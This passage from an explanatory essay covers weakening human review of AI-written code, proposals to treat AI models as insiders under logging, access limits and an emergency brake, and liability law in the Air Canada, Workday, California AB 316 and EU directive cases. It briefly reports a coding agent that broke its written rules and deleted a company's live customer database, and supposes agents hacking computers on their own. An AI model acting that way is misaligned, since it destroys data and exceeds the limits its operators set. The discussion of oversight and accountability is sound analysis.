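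The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise, possibly because much of the lost human review had added little or because automated review replaced it well enough. But He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that nothing got worse. It also comes from one company with generous AI budgets.

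*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same trend in projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests made without detectable AI use, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those made with it. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others, so AI may be reducing the attention that all code receives.

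*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that people involved in AI-written changes often steer the agent rather than independently check its code. Someone who directs an agent may overlook a mistake while doing so and overlook it again when reviewing the result, so the retailer's validator should not be the person who set up the agent.

Approval is a real check if the reviewer can see what will happen, has time to examine it and can refuse without being penalised. Where a person must approve every material action, Hsu and colleagues require the approver to see the specific resource the action will affect. A request to approve "delete volume" might not have helped Crane's team, but a request to approve "delete the live database used by all customers" probably would have.

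The retailer could also use its automated judge to reduce the number of cases a person has to review. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 143 refusals, and a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each for about £360 a month. Nearly one in three would contain an error, which would give her a reason to stay alert. The retailer would still need to sample the refusals the judge didn't flag.

### Treating models like insiders

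Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already give such people an identity, limit their access and log what they do. Nadella proposes similar controls for models, which would not depend on someone approving each step. He wants these controls outside the model so that they work even if it misbehaves, and describes this as separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

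Nadella's seven principles include continuous testing, records that people can read and nobody can secretly alter, and prompt disclosure of failures to those affected. Under them, no model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) highlights this ability to stop a model as an emergency brake. The brake would have been too slow to stop the deletion at PocketOS, but limited access would have prevented it. Microsoft sells AI products to businesses, so Nadella has a commercial interest in how they manage this risk, but most of these controls are long established in computer security.

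The comparison between AI systems and employees has limits. An employee can understand a rule, fear dismissal and apologise to a customer. Software cannot bear blame or pay compensation, and nothing equivalent to warning an employee would reliably change a model's behaviour. One faulty model can also make the same mistake in thousands of conversations at once, whereas employees usually make different mistakes, and more slowly.

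Treating software as an employee can also hide the people who made decisions about it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, objects to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. Medsker and Virmani object similarly to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that can work without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can adopt moral principles for itself. A company that says a failure happened because its agent acted autonomously may appear to have identified a culprit, even though people chose the agent's permissions and put it to work.

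This objection does not defeat Nadella's proposal, because the proposal uses the comparison to decide what a model may do, not whom to blame. Nadella says a company remains responsible for what a model does on its behalf, whatever assurances the provider gives. The retailer can give its agent a separate login and a spending limit, as it would for a new employee, but it should never list the agent in its table as holding a role.

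## Legal liability for errors made by AI systems

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm or to bear a penalty for it. It can exist without blame. It falls on people or organisations because courts do not treat software as a party that can owe money. The main legal grounds for a claim differ in what the claimant has to prove.

| Route | What the claimant has to prove | Carelessness or intent |
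|---|---|---|
| Contract | A binding promise that the company broke | Not needed |
| Negligence, including negligent misstatement | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and a resulting loss | Carelessness |
| Discrimination | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, or a practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification | Depends on the law and the type of claim |
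| Product liability in the EU | A defective product that caused one of the listed kinds of damage | Not needed |
| Consumer protection, often enforced by a regulator | A misleading or unfair practice | Usually not needed |

An AI system's unpredictability makes little difference to a claim that a company broke a promise, but it matters more when the claimant has to prove that the company was careless or that its errors form a pattern.

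### An airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

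To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, a customer must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost something as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found all five elements in the claim against Air Canada. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, with $650.88 for the overpaid fare and the rest for interest and fees.

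The case is famous but carries little legal weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow law scholars that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it did not produce and telling the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked.

A better-prepared company would probably have disputed that it was careless. If its tests had shown that the chatbot gave the right answer 999 times in 1,000, it could have argued that it had taken reasonable care. The customer could have replied that the company knew some people would get a false answer, and that it could have used fixed text for questions about fares. *Moffatt* does not settle which argument should win.

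Unpredictability can also make it harder for the customer to prove what the chatbot said, because the chatbot might give the right answer when someone repeats the question. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a customer without one may have to rely on the company's records. If the company doesn't produce them, an adjudicator may assume that they would have hurt its case. Rivers explained this rule and applied it to the amount of the bereavement fare.

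### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has since banned one version of Air Canada's argument. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), codified in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. If a car rental company sued in California over the PocketOS deletion, neither Cursor nor Railway could use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but each could point to the other's mistakes.

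A vendor cannot defend itself by saying that its agent acted alone, but it could recover part of that defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not its exact details, so a company that gives an agent a payment tool would struggle to argue that a wrong payment was unforeseeable. It would have a better case if the agent harmed someone in a new way, although the argument would be weaker once such an incident had been published.

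### Whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment software of the American company Workday and was rejected every time. He applied for one of them at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that federal discrimination laws did not cover it because it only sold software.

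The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the main claims proceed. The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts on its behalf. The alleged agent is therefore Workday itself, not its software. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person does the rejecting. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not sufficiently alleged that it found candidates for employers.

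Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers who use it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would succeed only if they knew. If the vendor were exempt too, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

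Mobley's surviving claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants. In December it approved a plan for notifying them, according to Charap and Houri (2023), whose case summary includes later updates. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held.

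In the latest major ruling, on June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law even for applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). If they prove their case, Workday will be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to screen people out. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not followed the correct procedure.

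No court has yet decided whether Workday's job screening software discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday as saying that the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

Random variation can help a defendant in such a case by making a gap between groups harder to detect, and one employer may never reject enough applicants to reveal it. A vendor's records may cover applicants to hundreds of employers, so suing the vendor may make a pattern easier to prove. Variation can also hurt the defendant, because once the plaintiffs have shown a disparate impact, an employer usually has to justify the practice as necessary for the job. That would be difficult if the same application could score well one day and badly the next.

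Private lawsuits have become more important because the federal government has stopped using the theory of disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate the theory from their enforcement of civil rights laws.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, even if they took every care. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. A company that sells an AI system under its own name counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, can also be liable.

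Suppose an AI system that controls a home's heating turns the boiler off on a freezing night and the pipes burst. Under the European Union's product liability directive, the owner has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer may replay the same night 100 times and find that the system leaves the heating on 99 times. This would not be a good defence, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and people can reasonably expect their heating never to switch itself off in a hard frost. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

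The owner may not know why the boiler went off, but three rules would help him:

- If he presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
- The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
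- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume it.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. According to the preamble, lacking a legally required logging function counts as breaking a safety rule, which will matter more once the AI Act's logging duties start. The claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI system works. A manufacturer that cannot explain its own product may therefore be worse off than one with good records.

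An AI system's unpredictability could help its manufacturer avoid liability, because there is an exemption for defects that the state of scientific knowledge made impossible to discover. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, even if the manufacturer did not have it. If 300 tests missed a fault that 30,000 would probably have found, the exemption seems unlikely to apply. Manufacturers also cannot escape liability for a defect that first appeared in a later software update under their control.

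The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work, so the car rental companies could not have used it to claim for their lost bookings. It also excludes purely financial loss and discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that this leaves out much of what an AI agent with access to a bank account might do. JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

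Wrong advice is a harder case because the preamble says that information is not a product. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical answer is a defect in the software or only bad information.

Because this is a directive, each member state must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. A&O Shearman's *Germany* reports that the German parliament gave its bill a first reading on March 4 and that the new law is due to take effect on the deadline. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* still described it as a draft in mid-2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a company on the directive alone, but courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

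A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, including some that product liability does not cover. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive such rules. A Green member defended the rules by arguing that unsafe products are not innovative, using an exploding phone charger as an example.

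### American regulators and the case for existing law

In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on September 25, 2026 that companies answer for what their AI agents do. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson saw no need yet for new laws. He compared an agent to a tool, saying that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The comparison fits an agent that follows a bad instruction better than one that deletes a database nobody told it to touch.

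The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial, so the FTC could bring a case over many wrongful refusals even if a single one would not justify it. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now need permanent records of who authorised each task and what limits applied. This is sensible advice, but Ferguson's speech does not create a legal duty to keep such records.

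Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argue more broadly that relying on existing law works better than writing new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". A good argument for this approach is that lawmakers do not have to predict every way an AI system might fail, because a company pays for the harm that actually happens. *Moffatt* and *Mobley* also show that existing law can apply to new software.

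Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that existing law may not make the creators liable. He says that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and yet "no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking law, for example, requires someone to access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a computer by itself, the company did not intend the break-in, and courts do not attribute intent to software. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee.

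Victims can still sue for negligence, but they must show that the company was careless, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. Weil's objection is therefore strongest when a careful company's agent causes financial harm in an unexpected way. He and Bessent disagree about whether current law would make creators pay for harm, not about whether they should.

Two proposals in Congress would set different standards of liability for AI developers. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. If a developer used the best available safeguards and its model still broke into a hospital's computers,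 the developer would probably not be liable under the senators' bill but could be under Trahan's. Neither proposal was law when Stanciuc reported on them on October 10.

Trahan's approach would close more of the gap Weil describes, because victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also make developers pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented, which might discourage them from releasing useful models. The senators' approach avoids this, but courts would have to decide what limit is reasonable while the technology keeps changing.

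### Contracts and insurance

A company that is liable to a customer can try to pass the cost to another company. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers discussing the Workday case advise employers to review their contracts with AI vendors, including the warranties (promises about the product) and indemnities (promises to cover the other party's losses). They also mention audit rights, which let a customer inspect how the system performs.

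An unpredictable system makes warranties harder to write, because no careful vendor would promise that every answer will be right. The retailer could instead ask for a limit on the error rate, such as a promise that no more than 1% of refusals will be wrong. Each month, reviewers would check 200 random refusals, and the vendor would pay a penalty if five or more were wrong. A vendor whose true error rate is exactly 1% would still pay in about 5% of months by chance. If the true rate is 2.5%, as with 50 wrongful refusals in 2,000, the vendor would pay in about 56% of months.

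Software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's total liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose the retailer pays £1,000 a month, so the cap is £12,000, and a faulty update makes the agent approve too many refunds over a three-day weekend. The payment software stops refunds at £20,000 a day, £8,000 more than the usual £12,000, so the retailer loses about £24,000. Because of the cap, it bears at least half the loss. Without the payment limit, the loss could be larger, and the retailer would bear everything above the cap.

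These terms do not bind the customer, who never agreed to them. The EU directive also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

Insurance can cover some of the remaining liability, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so even without the exclusion they would rarely pay for a loss such as a refused refund. A business worried about wrong advice or decisions usually needs separate cover for professional errors, and should check whether that policy also excludes AI.

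Insurers have reason to worry about many customers using the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing £100,000 in a year. The expected total is £10 million a year, whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, the total will be between about £8 million and £12 million in 95% of years. If all the businesses use one model and fail together, there will be no claims in most years, but about once a century the insurer will owe £1 billion. That would bankrupt a small insurer that could have survived independent losses.

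Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a system performs worse than it did at the start. Careful testing before release is therefore financially useful, because nobody can show that performance has fallen without a measured starting point.

### The refused refund in England and California

Suppose the customer who was refused a refund on her £90 coat lives in England. Her legal right to cancel an online purchase ended 14 days after delivery, and she asked for a refund on day 41, so her claim depends on the retailer's own 60-day holiday policy. If that policy was part of the terms on which she bought the coat, the retailer has broken its contract and owes her £90. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. The retailer cannot defend itself by showing that its agent usually applies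 the policy correctly, because the retailer made the promise to each customer.

A customer with the same terms in California would have much the same claim. AB 316 would add little, because a seller could not excuse a broken promise by blaming its software even before the law took effect. Product liability would not help in either place, because the customer lost only money.

The two legal systems differ more when there are many refusals or when the refusals affect some groups more than others.

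| | England | California |
|---|---|---|
| One valid claim refused | Refund under the contract | Refund under the contract |
| Many valid claims refused | The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for unfair practices | Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation |
| More refusals for people who write in a second language | Possible claim for indirect race discrimination, without proof of intent | State law protects people on the basis of their primary language, but claimants generally have to prove intent |

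If the agent wrongly refuses refunds to 50 customers in a month, those refunds total £4,500. A Californian prosecutor who can show that each refusal was an unlawful or unfair practice could seek up to $125,000 for the same month. The retailer's greatest legal risk therefore comes from letting the errors continue.

The discrimination claims would depend on evidence that neither customer has. In England, the claimant could rely on a test in which the agent refused requests in imperfect English more often than fluent versions of the same requests. The retailer would then have to show that using the agent was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which would be difficult if employees could have checked the refusals for £1,000 a month. In California, the same test would usually not be enough, because a biased result does not prove that the retailer meant to discriminate. The claimant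 would have a stronger argument about intent if the retailer had run the test itself, seen the gap and left the agent unchanged, but intent could still be difficult to prove.
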